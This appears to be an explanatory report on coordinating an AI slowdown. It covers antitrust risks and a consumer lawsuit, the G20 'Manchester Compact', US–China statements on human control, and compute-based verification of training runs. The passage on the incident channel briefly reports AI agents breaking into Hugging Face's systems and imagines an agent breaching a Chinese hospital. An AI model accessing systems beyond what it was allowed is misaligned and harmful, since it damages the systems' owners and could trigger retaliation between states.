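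Companies have much more freedom to cooperate on safety in other ways. They can usually share test methods or help write an open technical standard. They can also lobby together for a law that limits them all, and if Congress passes it, they no longer need an agreement with each other. Lawfare argues that real and perceived legal uncertainty nevertheless discourages developers from working together on safety, and that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

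Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The complaint describes a possible harm to paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

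The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. A company that slows down on its own does not break the law, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that each developer could adopt individually, which is legally safer than signing a pact. But individual limits give rivals less protection, because a company that has promised them nothing can drop its limit at any time.

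An exemption from Congress would remove this problem. The Justice Department could also tell companies in advance that it did not intend to sue over a particular plan, but private plaintiffs could still sue. A middle course is for companies to coordinate under government supervision. In 2020, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement under the Defense Production Act that let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic and gave them a defence against antitrust claims for actions within its terms. Miller, a lawyer, similarly finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more coordination than the demand for a waiver suggests.

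### Rules that suit the incumbents

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

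Companies have abused safety standards before. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a fire safety association might approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which narrowly failed. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the leading steel conduit maker.

A ceiling on capability would not obviously protect the leading AI companies, because they would have to stop there while smaller ones caught up. As with licensing, the greater danger to newcomers comes from the conditions attached, such as a committee on which only existing developers can vote. Customers could also be harmed, because companies that no longer had to outdo each other could cut research spending and keep prices high.

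A narrow exemption could reduce both dangers. It could cover only training and use above a stated threshold, exclude discussion of prices or customers, require a government official at every meeting, and expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. An exemption for whatever the companies consider necessary for safety would deserve the suspicion Ferguson and the others have expressed.

### The Manchester Compact

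American companies could follow such a pact and still worry about developers in China, whom only governments can bind. On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

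The G20 includes the United States and China, so it can bring together the governments that matter most. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are political promises with no penalties for breaking them. The record of earlier AI summits is discouraging. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised the danger of catastrophic harm from AI but set no limits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

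Disclosing incidents may be the most useful part of the compact, because a government could act on a prompt warning even if no country had agreed to a limit. Independent checks could develop into verification. No one can yet measure "human control", so the compact would still need a threshold. Britain is also asking other countries for commitments that its own law does not require. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

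### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China discussed AI at a summit in September 2026 and again in November, when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The two governments have produced more statements than commitments.

| When | What | Who said so, and how firmly |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | The US government announced both |
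| November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump said the leaders agreed, but gave no details |
| November | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said so, but no written statement from the talks included it |

The September entry comes from Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Thorbecke (2026) reports the two leaders' positions in *The AI arms race has a new front*, and Bessent's claim is in Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

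Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but an official who wants to hold China to the promise has no text to cite, and neither side has defined what taking part in a decision means. A person who approves 200 targets in an hour takes part in each decision, but has an average of only 18 seconds to consider it. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments wrote in their accounts of a meeting that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though this was a single sentence with no means of verification.

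The incident channel is modest but could matter sooner than the guardrails. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if China believed it.

### How one country could check another's training

Governments could probably verify computing power more easily than perplexity, because measuring perplexity would require access to another country's secret models. Computing power depends on chips and electricity, which are hard to hide in large amounts.

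A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 29,000 modern AI chips running for 100 days, if each carried out roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With cooling, the chips would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

Inspectors could begin with the chip factories, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Each country would declare where its chips were, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and compare electricity use with the declarations. Satellites could help them look for large sites that a country had not declared.

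Counting chips is not enough, because a country that declared 100,000 chips for serving customers could secretly use 29,000 of them for training. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to check that the snapshots matched the record. The developer could then prove what it had trained without handing over the model.

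Nobody has tried this kind of verification between rival states. Most chips in use today were not designed to keep the necessary records, and engineers do not know whether a chip could keep them accurately if a government with full physical access tried to tamper with it. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder because the model spends much of its time generating answers, much as it does when serving customers. Smuggled chips would not appear in any declaration. The computing threshold would also need to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could get the same result after two years with a ninth of the computing power.

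The history of arms control suggests that inspections are worthwhile. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. But inspections were not enough to preserve the missile treaty, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. When one state breaks an agreement, the only penalty available to the others is often to leave, although countries that control the supply of chips could also stop selling them to the violator.

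In June, OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo. Negotiating such a body would take years, but countries that already trust each other could start testing its methods now. For example, American and British inspectors could each try to find a training run that the other country's engineers were hiding in a single data centre, and publish how often they succeeded.
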